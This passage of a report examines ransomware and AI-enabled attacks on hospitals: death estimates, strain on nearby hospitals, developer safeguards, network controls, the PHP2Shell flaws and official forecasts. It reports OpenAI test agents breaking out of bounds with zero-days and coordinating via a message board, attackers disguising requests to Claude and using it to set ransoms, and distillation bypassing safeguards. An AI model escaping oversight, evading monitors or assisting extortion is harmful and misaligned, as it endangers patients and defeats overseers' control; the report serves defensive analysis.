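Such a coincidence is unlikely to recur across dozens of attacks. The economists checked whether a hospital's patient numbers, revenue, mix of patients or death rate in one week predicted an attack in the next, and none of them did. Patients already admitted when an attack began could not have avoided the hospital because of it. That makes them better to study than people who arrive later, because a hospital under attack sends some patients elsewhere and those it keeps may be unusually sick or unusually well.

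The pattern of deaths also fits. In the manuscript, the rise was between 1.28 and 1.87 points in the 31 most disruptive attacks, in which news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care, compared with 0.77 to 1.23 points across all attacks. Black patients had a larger rise still, of more than 2 points. Straw and colleagues note that the published paper also found larger effects among patients in intensive care and those with several illnesses, who are most likely to be harmed by a missing record or a late test.

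### Where the estimate is weak

The manuscript's smaller estimate, 0.77 points, came from a comparison with all the hospitals in the same state outside the attacked region. It had a 7% probability of arising by chance if attacks had no effect, above the usual 5% threshold. The published paper narrows the comparison to hospitals that resemble the attacked ones and estimates 1.27 points. Matching is a sensible improvement, but the estimated effect evidently depends on which hospitals are used for comparison.

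Two very large attacks, on Universal Health Services and Hackensack Meridian Health, account for many of the patients. Without them the estimates fall only slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points, but the first is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

A more serious problem is that the manuscript found no rise in deaths within 30 days, a measure that also counts people who die after leaving hospital. An outage may delay discharge, so that some people who would have died at home or in a hospice die in hospital instead. If so, part of the rise in hospital deaths reflects where people died. But the confidence intervals for 30-day deaths include a rise of more than 1 point, so they cannot rule out an effect as large as the one on hospital deaths.

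The study also leaves out most younger patients, whose death rate is usually lower. The attacked hospitals were larger than their matched counterparts, averaging 3,334 Medicare admissions against 2,775, and fewer of them were the small, mostly rural hospitals that the government classes as critical access. An attack that a hospital kept quiet would not be in the database. Quiet attacks were probably mild, so the average attack may do less harm than the study estimates. But the estimate also leaves out anyone who died because an ambulance had to drive further.

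*Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports that nearly 75% of attacks on hospitals affected care, compared with the 44.4% that Weiss cited for healthcare organisations of all kinds.

### Deaths linked to particular attacks

Officials have linked very few individual deaths to cyberattacks. The clearest case followed the 2024 attack on Synnovis, a company that tests blood for London hospitals. Straw and colleagues count 170 reported incidents of patient harm from cancelled transfusions and operations, and one confirmed death. King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust, which investigated the death, said in 2025 that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors.

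Two earlier cases are more doubtful. In 2020 a woman in Germany died after an ambulance took her past a hospital that ransomware had disabled. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infant Fatality Could Be First Recorded Ransomware Death* cites later reports that she was so badly injured that she would probably have died even if the hospital had admitted her.

In the other case, a baby was born at Springhill Memorial Hospital in Alabama with the umbilical cord around her neck, suffered brain damage and died several months later. Ransomware had locked the display where staff would usually have seen the baby's heart rate, and the hospital's systems were down for eight days. Her mother argued in court that fewer staff were watching the labour as a result. The hospital denied wrongdoing. The parties settled, so no court decided whether the outage caused the death.

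One officially confirmed death is consistent with an estimate of 69 to 76. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients die during an attack when 37 would normally have died. Doctors could not say which 13 of the 50 would otherwise have lived, because many were already very ill and a late test result is only one of many things that went wrong. Economists need only a reliable count of how many more people died than expected, but a court or an inquest needs proof that the attack caused a particular person's death.

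### What happens at the hospitals next door

Neprash's team found in a manuscript that total emergency visits across a region stayed about the same during an attack, so nearby hospitals must have taken nearly all the patients the attacked hospital lost. Nationally, one in four hospital markets had such a shift in patients at some point between 2016 and 2021, although only about 4% of hospitals were attacked. Abouk and Powell found a similar pattern in California, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital ransomware attacks spike volumes at nearby EDs, study finds* (2024), but they did not measure what happened to the patients.

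Neprash and colleagues found no rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals. Among patients already in other hospitals in the region, the death rate changed by 0.13 percentage points, well within the range of chance. The study covered about two million admissions, far more than any other study of neighbouring hospitals.

After a ransomware attack in San Diego, doctors found strain on nearby hospitals and, in one group of patients, worse outcomes. The attack disabled four hospitals with about a quarter of the county's inpatients on 1 May 2021, and the disruption lasted four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, a 2023 study by Christian Dameff and colleagues, covers 19,857 visits to the emergency departments of two unaffected hospitals before, during and after the attack. During the attack, daily visits rose by 15% and ambulance arrivals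 by 35%. The typical wait for a treatment area grew from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without seeing a clinician rose from 158 to 360.

Confirmed stroke cases at the two hospitals rose from 22 to 47, but patients waited no longer for a brain scan. Some of the extra visits may have been unrelated to the attack, since in the four weeks after the attacked hospitals recovered, daily visits were still 10% above their level before the attack.

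*Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) covers cardiac arrests at the same two hospitals in the same weeks. Among people whose hearts had stopped before they reached hospital, 4 of 10 recovered with good brain function in the four weeks before the attack, 1 of 22 during it, and 5 of 12 in the four weeks after. To explain the drop, Pham and colleagues suggest that ambulances may have taken longer to arrive or that crowded hospitals may have given worse care, but they lacked complete records of ambulance times.

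The fall from 40% to 4.5% is large but based on very few people. If one more of the 22 had recovered well, the probability of seeing such a gap by chance would have risen from about 2% to about 6%. Four patients left hospital alive in each period. Pham's and Dameff's teams studied the same attack at the same hospitals and share several members, so their results are not independent.

| Study | Whom it covers | Size | Result at neighbouring hospitals |
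|---|---|---|---|
| Neprash and colleagues | Medicare patients already in hospital when a neighbour came under attack | About 2 million admissions, 74 attacks | More patients, no detectable rise in deaths |
| Abouk and Powell | Everyone at hospitals near an attacked one in California | Weekly totals for each hospital | More emergency visits; outcomes not measured |
| Dameff and colleagues | Everyone who came to two emergency departments | 19,857 visits, one attack | Longer waits; stroke scans no slower |
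| Pham and colleagues | People with a cardiac arrest at the same two hospitals | 78 arrests, one attack | Fewer good recoveries |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different patients. Neprash's main test covers people who already had a bed in the neighbouring hospital, while Pham's patients arrived by ambulance in the most urgent condition. A large average can also hide harm to a small group. If 40% of the 22 patients had survived, as in the previous month, about nine would have lived instead of four. Five extra deaths among the roughly 1,700 patients whom the two emergency departments admitted that month would raise the death rate by only 0.3 percentage points. The confidence interval for Neprash's regional estimate reaches 0.4 points, so even with two million admissions the study could not rule out an increase of 0.3 points.

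Neprash's estimate for the nearest neighbouring hospitals alone is much less precise and is consistent with a rise of 0.9 points. The most reasonable conclusion is that neighbouring hospitals protect most patients from one hospital's outage, but that people who need treatment within minutes may be harmed.

### When many hospitals fail at once

Most published death estimates come from attacks that left neighbouring hospitals working, so the attacked hospitals could divert new patients and transfer some existing ones. Both would be harder if a swarm or a failed supplier disabled most of a region's hospitals.

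Suppose a region has four equal hospitals, each with room for 100 patients and 85 in its beds. An attack on a hospital sends a fifth of its patients, or 17, to the hospitals still working, a loss within the range that Neprash and colleagues measured. If one hospital is hit, the other three take about 6 extra patients each and have 91. If two are hit, the remaining two have 102 each, slightly over capacity. If three are hit, the last one has to take 51 extra patients, for a total of 136. Real hospitals would cancel planned operations to make room, so the exact figures are only illustrative. But the burden on each working hospital grows much faster than the number of hospitals attacked, so three simultaneous outages would probably cause more than three times as many deaths as one.

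The best-measured wide outage, the 2017 WannaCry attack, was less severe than this reasoning suggests. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that total admissions fell by about 6% a day at infected hospitals, with no significant change in activity across the whole health service and no increase in deaths. The attack led to almost 20,000 cancelled appointments, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*. But as Dameff and colleagues point out, it was halted in less than 24 hours and recovery was fairly quick. Most English hospitals were also still working, so infected hospitals had many working hospitals nearby.

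The 2021 attack on Ireland's health service is closer to the worst case, because it took down clinical and administrative systems across the national network. The published accounts that Straw and colleagues review describe interrupted radiotherapy, missing scans and surgeons unable to assess patients at other sites, but do not estimate deaths. The Synnovis attack took out one shared service, so the affected hospitals kept their own computers but could not get blood tests at the normal speed. The Change Healthcare outage was much wider than either, but it mostly stopped payments and paperwork, so it is a poor guide to what happens when wards lose their records.

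When a single rural hospital fails, the effect may resemble a regional outage. In another study by Neprash's team, cited by Straw and colleagues, the nearest working hospital was 4 to 7 times further away for attacked rural hospitals than for urban ones. Ambulance diversion may delay treatment by a few minutes for an urban stroke patient, but it may delay a rural one until treatment no longer works. Few of the attacked hospitals in the mortality study were small and rural, so its estimates may be too low for such hospitals. According to *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026), Neprash began a study in 2026 of attacks on rural hospitals and on safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor and uninsured patients.

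## What could prevent, stop or limit an attack

The developer of a commercial AI model can block an attacker's requests or close the account before the attacker reaches a hospital's network. If it does neither, the hospital has to keep the intruder from spreading, or keep treating patients while it rebuilds its systems.

### Safeguards on commercial models

Developers train their models to decline harmful requests and run classifiers, separate programs that flag signs of misuse in a model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI says its filters block dangerous hacking tasks before they reach the models its customers use, and would have flagged the high-risk answers that its agents gave in ExploitGym. But ExploitGym's prompts are explicit requests for an attack, which are easy to flag. The spies who used Claude in 2025 disguised their requests by claiming to be testing defences for a security company.

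Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail to analyse. Some bans came late. Particle News' *Anthropic details AI-driven extortion spree as it tightens safeguards on Claude* describes an attacker who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare and emergency services. The attacker demanded ransoms of about $75,000 to more than $500,000, which Claude helped set by analysing the victims' finances. Anthropic banned the accounts and built a classifier to catch similar attacks, but only after the data had been stolen.

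Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group of extortionists broke into a software provider and took data from about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Closing attackers' accounts does not stop them when they use someone else's. In several intrusions, the group stole victims' keys to AI services, and it used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

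A stricter approach is to limit who can use a model at all. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. Security Management's *A Recent Cyberattack Nearly Ran Itself* reports that about 40 organisations got access and that they supply technology for critical infrastructure. A hospital benefits from a supplier's fix only after installing it.

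Anthropic has since sold models of this class to the public with filters. Its November models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, share the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against hacking, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

Anthropic found no hacking with Fable or Mythos among the operations it disrupted up to August. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Fable had been on sale only since June and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects. The one case involving this class of model was distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation can bypass every safeguard described here, because the new model can have much of the original's skill without its filters.

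### What the hundredfold reduction measures

OpenAI found that the setup its customers use could cut break-ins more than a hundredfold compared with the sparser instructions it uses to test research models. This finding comes from preliminary experiments with a test OpenAI built after the July incident. OpenAI credits the drop to ChatGPT's setup in one part of its report and to the setup of Codex, its coding agent, in another. It doesn't give the starting rate or the number of runs, and its phrase "can drop" may describe the best result rather than a typical one.

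Even a hundredfold drop in the share of agents that break out of bounds would leave some risk when many agents are running. If 5% of agents broke out under the sparse instructions and 0.05% under the standard ones, the expected number among 20,000 agents would fall from 1,000 to 10. At least one agent would still almost certainly break out, and in July a single agent's discovery was enough to let hundreds of others in.

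The finding is about accidents, so it offers little reassurance about criminal use. A criminal who builds an attack system around a model can replace the standard instructions, which encourage the model to stay within its task.

OpenAI also recommends that customers have a second model review risky actions before an agent takes them. When OpenAI replayed parts of the July incident, it found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff who receive such an alert now have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made these estimates, so the monitoring will probably do less well against something new. Still, the 30-minute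 rule corrects the mistake of 27 June, when staff saw the agents' message board and let the test continue.

### Open-weight models

None of these controls works on an open-weight model once an attacker has downloaded it. Anthropic reports that free software for running teams of attacking agents now reproduces much of the system that the 2025 spies had to build themselves.

Safeguards on commercial models therefore mainly delay attackers by 4 to 7 months, the time open-weight models take to catch up with the leading closed ones. Organisations typically take 43 days to finish installing a security fix, so the delay allows about three to five rounds of patching. It is far too short to replace old scanners or redesign a hospital's network. Safeguards on the newest models also do less to protect a hospital with years-old flaws, because weaker models can already exploit those flaws.

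### Deterrence

States have several reasons not to attack hospitals. The laws of war protect hospitals, and in 2015 a UN expert group that included the United States, Russia and China agreed that states should not knowingly damage infrastructure that serves the public. A state that disrupts another country's hospitals also risks sanctions or retaliation. It would usually gain little, because most state hackers want information and work best unnoticed.

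These reasons are weaker for a state that is already isolated. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a North Korean intelligence operative with extorting American hospitals to pay for further espionage. In 2020 they had charged six Russian officers over NotPetya, but the charges did not lead to a trial. AI may weaken deterrence further by making attackers harder to identify. Anthropic says skill is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because lone criminals can now run campaigns that once needed a state's resources.

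Some criminals avoid hospitals, probably because attacking them attracts police attention, and others relent after an attack. In 2020 a gang disabled a hospital in Düsseldorf, apparently intending to attack the university, and handed over the decryption key when police told it that it had hit a hospital instead. The gang that attacked Ireland's health service in 2021 gave away its key within a week, though it still threatened to publish patients' data. LockBit, a gang that rents out its ransomware, apologised in 2022 after a partner attacked a children's hospital in Toronto.

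This restraint doesn't last. ALPHV BlackCat also told its partners to leave hospitals alone, but it dropped the rule after the FBI disrupted its operations in December 2023. Healthcare organizations then became the gang's most common victims, according to a February 2024 US government advisory. One of them was Change Healthcare. An attacker who regrets an attack also needs a working decryption key to reverse it. JadePuffer's agent never saved one, so its operator could not have undone the damage.

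Threats of arrest or retaliation can affect the company that runs an escaped agent, but not the agent itself, which does not weigh those risks. Lawsuits, fines and lost customers give a developer reasons to contain its tests. They work best when outsiders learn of an escape quickly, but Australia did not learn of the Medicare breach for 83 days.

### Controls inside the hospital's network

If segmentation keeps the reception computers from connecting to the laboratory's server, an attacker who takes over a reception computer still has to find another way to the laboratory. Chik's *A Defense-in-Depth Response to PHP2Shell* summarises the defence in two questions: can an attack reach the vulnerable program, and where can the attacker go from there? Chik works for Akamai, which sells segmentation, but OpenAI also recommends segmentation.

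A blocked connection stops the thousandth attempt as well as the first, so faster attackers do not weaken it. However, agents search more thoroughly for connections that somebody forgot to block. OpenAI's agents got out through a shared software store, and hospitals have similar shared systems, such as the staff login directory and the EHR.

Strong authentication requires more than a password to log in. With multifactor authentication, staff also need something like a code from a phone, so a stolen password has little value by itself. In the Journal of AHIMA, Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC recommends building defences around identity, by giving each account only the permissions it needs and continuously checking that logged-in users are who they claim to be. Strong authentication also holds up well against fast attacks. It is weaker for machines that log in to other machines, such as an analyser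 that sends results to the EHR, because they often use a stored password and have no phone to receive a code.

Faster attacks weaken patching more than any other control. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* reports figures from two annual security studies, M-Trends and Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report. The average time between the publication of a flaw and its use in attacks fell from 63 days in 2018 to about seven in 2025, while the median time organisations took to finish installing a fix rose from 32 days to 43. An organisation that took 43 days would have finished 20 days before attacks began at the 2018 pace, but about 36 days after they began at the 2025 pace.

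Isolation means disconnecting a suspicious machine or cancelling an account before the intruder can use it further. It is less effective against faster attackers when a person has to make the decision. Weiss recommends software that isolates machines and suspends stolen credentials automatically. Automatic isolation would keep up with an agent, but in a hospital a false alarm could cut off a computer that somebody is using to treat a patient. A reasonable compromise is to decide in advance which machines the software may disconnect by itself, such as office computers, and which need a quick call to the ward first.

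OpenAI's advice to use several independent controls works only if the controls are independent. If three such controls each stop nine attacks in ten, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if a single administrator's account can switch off all three, an attacker who steals that account faces none of them. OpenAI also wants organisations to continuously attack their own networks with AI agents, to find such gaps before attackers do. The computing is cheap, judging by AISI's simulated attacks, but the harder part for a hospital is making sure the tests don't disrupt the wards.

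### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In October 2026 defenders had to protect much of the web against flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had noticed several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody could exploit them and nobody fixed them. In 2026 the security company Calif used AI to build working attacks on two of the bugs, which became known as PHP2Shell. In ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, the consultant Daniel Card stresses that a person decided where the AI should look.

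Defenders had a head start because the researchers told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and it spent months arranging for the biggest web hosts to get the fix first. But Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, and the details then leaked two days early, so the foundation rushed out its fix on 21 October. In Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln says that attempted attacks rose from thousands to tens of thousands within minutes and soon reached millions.

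Many organisations took their websites offline as a precaution, including Australia's cyber agency, which took down the site that carried its advice on the flaws. Mint's *Why a PHP bug is a business risk* lists Dutch hospital websites among those affected. A hospital can still treat patients without a website, but the shutdowns show that fear of an attack can disrupt services even when no attacker gets in.

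Patching started quickly and then slowed. About 4.3 million PHP services received the update on each of the first two days after release, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026), which uses data from the internet-scanning company Censys. After nearly a week, only about a quarter of the services that disclosed their version had a fixed one, and 32.5 million did not. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* reports that daily updates had fallen to about 346,000. At that rate, patching the rest would have taken another three months.

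About 24 million of the 43 million PHP services that disclosed their version ran releases too old to receive a ready-made fix, and only 8.8 million vulnerable ones could move straight to a fixed version. The number at risk was probably smaller than these figures suggest, since some suppliers repair old versions without changing the version number. O'Reilly points out that PHP also runs internal tools and the control pages of network equipment, so a hospital could depend on an old version without knowing it.

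Mass break-ins did not follow. On 26 October, SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that attacks had succeeded against decoys set up to be easy targets, but that no other victims had been publicly reported. Three weeks after the fix, ITPro reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Attacks that worked in a laboratory usually failed elsewhere because servers differ so much. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 says many of the attack programs in circulation were clearly AI-generated by people who lacked the expertise to make them work.

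The most serious known attackers were skilled. *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) describes an AI-assisted group, apparently linked to China, that combined the PHP flaws with another one. It took control of 25 machines used to protect or manage networks, some of them linked to the US government. Infosecurity Magazine's *Palo Alto Fixes Fragnesia Kernel Bug Chained With PHP2Shell in Firewall Attacks* reports that only about 0.02% of Palo Alto Networks' devices were open to this attack, because the rest did not have their control pages exposed to the internet. This old, simple precaution protected those customers before any patch existed. But hospitals, like these customers, depend on suppliers to fix flaws, and the manufacturer did not fix the second flaw until 25 November, six months after it became public.

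Defenders partly succeeded in the emergency. They gave the largest hosts a head start, and slow patching elsewhere did less harm than it might have because the flaws were hard to exploit. Whittaker concludes, "We got lucky". If the flaws had been easier to exploit, attackers could have reached tens of millions of unpatched services. Trail of Bits, a competitor of the researchers, says it has built a reliable attack but has not released it, so the difficulty protects only against less skilled attackers.

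The count of victims may also rise, because confirmed break-ins usually surface weeks or months later, according to O'Reilly. One form of the attack could read passwords from a server's memory without leaving any program behind, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*. A hospital that installed the fix but kept its old passwords could still be vulnerable. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

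More emergencies like this are likely. In November researchers used AI to find another serious PHP flaw. Blaze Media's *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open* (2026) reports that a fix was available and no attacks were known. It quotes the researcher Jerry Gamblin, who calculated that the public catalogue of software flaws took more than 18 years to reach its first 100,000 entries, but gained 100,000 in 322 days in 2026, about 310 a day. AI helps defenders by finding flaws before attackers do, but someone still has to install the fixes.

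### Keeping patients safe after an attack

Backups determine how much a hospital can recover without paying a ransom. An intruder with an administrator's powers can usually reach any backup that stays connected to the network, so at least one copy should be offline or immutable (unchangeable for a set period). Ireland's health service copied its backups to offline tape only periodically. PwC, which reviewed the 2021 attack on the service, thought much of the data might have been lost if the gang had not released the decryption key for free. Weiss adds that hospitals should regularly test their backups by restoring them.

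Backups don't make recovery quick, because the hospital also has to make sure the intruder is gone. Infosecurity Magazine describes an attack on Zeabur, a software hosting company, in which staff replaced a stolen key. The next scheduled backup copied the new key, and the attacker, who could read the backups, used it a few hours later. A similar mistake at a hospital could force staff to restart the recovery.

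Downtime drills prepare staff for the weeks between an attack and recovery. Weiss wants hospitals to identify the systems whose loss would harm patients most, such as the EHR, laboratory and imaging, and to test a recovery plan for each. Howard Hughes of the consultancy LRQA told ITPro that organisations should check whether their plans work with no notice. A drill that lasts one morning will not show whether the forms run out on the third day or whether the night shift knows how to order a blood test on paper. Drills should cover inpatients as well as new emergencies, because patients already in hospital are more likely to die during an attack.

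A regional plan sets out in advance which hospitals will take patients from a hospital that is attacked. Dameff and colleagues, who studied the San Diego attack, concluded that communities should treat an attack on a hospital as a regional disaster. Hospitals already have plans like this for floods and mass casualties, and during the Covid-19 pandemic several American states ran centres that moved patients from full hospitals to emptier ones. For a cyberattack, the plan also needs a way to share bed numbers without the usual computers, and an agreement on which planned operations to postpone. In the earlier example with two of four hospitals disabled, postponing enough operations to free ten beds at each remaining hospital would have reduced each one from just over capacity to 92 patients for 100 beds.

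Plans to send patients to other hospitals work best when the hospitals do not share computer systems. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that a 2024 ransomware attack on Ascension, a network of 140 hospitals in 19 states, forced several of its hospitals to divert ambulances. One intrusion can disable both a hospital and the sister hospitals where it would naturally send patients.

Hospitals can also warn one another. Weiss explains that one hospital may see only part of an attack, and that sharing suspicious web addresses or malicious files helps others look for the same signs. AI makes this somewhat less effective, because a list of known malicious files can soon be out of date. Anthropic describes Russian spies whose agents automatically rebuilt their tools whenever security products detected them. Information about how an attacker behaves should stay useful for longer. Sharing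 also helps only the hospitals that an attacker has not yet reached, so it is less useful against a swarm that attacks many at once.

### How ready hospitals are

Small and rural hospitals are the least prepared, according to the available surveys. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cybersecurity takes back seat at rural hospitals facing Medicaid cuts* describes a 2025 Black Book Research survey of 187 leaders at American hospitals with fewer than 150 beds. It found that 73% considered their defences inadequate, up from 61% in 2023. It also found that 59% had no dedicated team watching for attacks around the clock and relied on general IT staff instead, so even a conspicuous attack could go unnoticed overnight.

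Lack of money is a large part of the problem. Help Net Security's *Why rural hospitals are losing the cybersecurity battle* reports on a survey by Paubox, which sells secure email to healthcare organisations. Half of rural providers named their budget as a main barrier to better security tools, nearly twice the share of urban providers. Many administrators in the Black Book survey chose to spend the money they had on patient care, which can be the right choice for a hospital that might otherwise close a ward.

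Larger organisations have weaknesses too. TechTarget (2025) describes a study of 69 American healthcare organisations and insurers, surveyed in late 2024 and sponsored partly by the American Hospital Association. KLAS Research's *Healthcare Organizations’ Strengths & Opportunities Around Cybersecurity Maturity* summarises the same study and finds that the organisations were still more reactive than proactive. They assessed themselves, and organisations that volunteer for such a study probably take security more seriously than most, so the average hospital may be less prepared. These surveys also predate the agent attacks of 2026, and while some hospitals may have improved since then, attackers have improved as well.

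Small hospitals can start with the cheapest measures. Health-ISAC's *Rural Hospitals Turn to Threat Intelligence Networks to Strengthen Cybersecurity Defenses* recommends shared warnings as a defence that does not need a large budget. Multifactor authentication, offline backups and drills for working on paper also cost much less than replacing equipment. Round-the-clock monitoring costs more, but several hospitals could share one team.

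### Hospital cybersecurity rules

The main rules in force in December 2026 require hospitals to manage their risks but leave many of the details to them. In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals to assess the risks to electronic patient data and plan for backups, recovery and emergency operation. In January 2025 the health department proposed adding specific requirements, including multifactor authentication, segmentation and plans to restore critical systems within 72 hours. In the European Union, the NIS2 directive requires medium-sized and large healthcare providers to manage security risks, including those from suppliers. They must give an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Many countries missed the October 2024 deadline for writing the directive into national law. In the United Kingdom, the Network and Information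 Systems Regulations 2018 require NHS trusts to protect their systems and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and NHS organisations assess their own security every year. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend the regulations to more IT companies and critical suppliers, which would cover attacks like the one on Synnovis. A report within 72 hours is useful to regulators who need to know what happened, but agents that can gain privileged access within hours could reach many other hospitals before it is due.

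## How security researchers judge the likelihood

Nobody has reported a swarm disabling a hospital, so security researchers have no past cases to calculate the odds from. They rely on intelligence about attackers, the opinions of former officials, tests of AI models and counts of ransomware attacks. Some of this evidence is about what attackers could do and some is about what victims think happened to them, so the results are hard to compare.

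### What "unlikely" means in an official assessment

The NCSC gives its forecasts in words that stand for ranges of probability, using the same scale as other British government intelligence analysts. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic research and public sources.

| Term | Probability | What the NCSC expected by 2027 |
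|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 5% or less | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Someone develops fully automated, advanced attacks |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay the same |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Criminals use AI more |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | AI shortens the time between the publication of a flaw and its use in attacks |

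The NCSC's "unlikely" still allowed about a three in ten chance of fully automated, advanced attacks, and the NCSC also warned that technical surprise was likely. Since then, an agent has carried out most or all of the JadePuffer attack. In November 2026 Google researchers described what they called the world's first fully automated cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers, according to HeadTopics' *Wave of IT outages and cyberattacks raises alarm as vulnerabilities surge*.

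Whether the NCSC's forecast failed depends on what counts as "advanced". JadePuffer's agent attacked neglected servers, which is not an advanced operation. OpenAI's agents came closer to one in July, when they used zero-days against a company with its own security team, though nobody had built them as a weapon. Even a clear case would not prove the forecast wrong, because events given a 30% probability should happen about three times in ten. Only a long series of forecasts could show whether the NCSC's percentages are accurate.

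The forecast about published flaws has held up well, but it was a safer one because that interval had been shrinking for years. An earlier forecast is harder to check. In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the following two years. Attacks did increase, but nobody knows how many there would have been without AI.

The assessment gives no probability that an attack will close a hospital. Britain counts health among its critical national infrastructure, so the "realistic possibility" covers hospitals, but a hospital can become more vulnerable without anyone attacking it. American agencies have mostly published warnings about attacks already under way. *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware* (Sunnucks, 2026) quotes the FBI's November advisory, which dates the use of the multi-agent tool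 it describes to at least August 2026. That is good evidence that attackers are using agents, but a hospital cannot use it to judge whether its yearly risk is 1% or 20%.

### Seven experts on the worst case

In February 2026, Axios asked seven former officials and security experts for *The Big One* what a major AI-enabled cyberattack would look like. Several mentioned water and electricity. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, listed healthcare among the likely targets. He expected an attack on one industry or a few specific targets, because it would make no sense for an attacker to use its best weapons on everything at once. Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, was particularly worried about hospitals and said it was already theoretically possible to misuse an AI model to attack them.

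The experts tended to think that accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, said that a state that had already broken into systems essential to food or water supplies could lose control of an AI agent there and cause an outage it never intended. He doubted that a state would attack deliberately, because the United States would retaliate, and not necessarily only in cyberspace.

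In Nakasone's scenario, a hostile state deliberately plants the agent, as a criminal would, but the damage is accidental, as it might be with an escaped test model. Threats of retaliation would therefore do little to prevent the damage, except by discouraging the state from breaking in at all. The nearest precedent is NotPetya, whose makers lost control of where it spread.

Interviews like these can reveal dangers that statistics miss, but they are a poor guide to probability, because a journalist who asks seven people about the worst case will hear about bad cases even if they are unlikely. None of the seven gave a percentage. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, came closest when he called an attack of unprecedented scale "assured" and guessed it might come in one year or five.

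The record of such warnings is a reason for caution. Leon Panetta, one of the seven, warned as defense secretary in 2012 that a cyberattack could be as destructive as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Cuthbertson (2025), in *Why the record-breaking number of cyberattacks could be a prelude*, judged that nothing had yet come close. If the yearly chance of such an attack were 10%, the probability of twelve years without one would be 0.9^12, or about 28%; at 30% a year, it would be about 1%. The record is therefore evidence against the most alarming estimates for those years, but much weaker evidence about years in which attackers have capable AI agents.

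### A crisis that the organisers invented

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four role-playing exercises that RAND began running in spring 2025. In total, 50 participants played senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the US president on security. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Each exercise took about two hours.

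At the start of the exercise, participants learned of a huge cyberattack on robots, drones, driverless vehicles, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world and taking over factories. The agents' motive was unknown.

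The participants' advice depended on who they thought was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly do both, so many participants wanted a faster way to trace an attack to its source. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

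The exercises provide no evidence that such an attack is likely. The organisers invented the attack and set it 12 to 18 months ahead to explore a near-term crisis. Many participants thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but that conclusion also follows from the scenario, in which the agents had already spread everywhere.

The exercises show that officials would lack knowledge they need in a crisis. Participants wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure before agents reached it, but they did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how to shut them down selectively. They were also unsure about the side effects of their emergency measures, which could be severe for hospitals that had to disconnect from the internet.

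### What AI developers count as critical

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set capability levels at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for hacking. A model is "High" if it removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find zero-days in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks that use them, all without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

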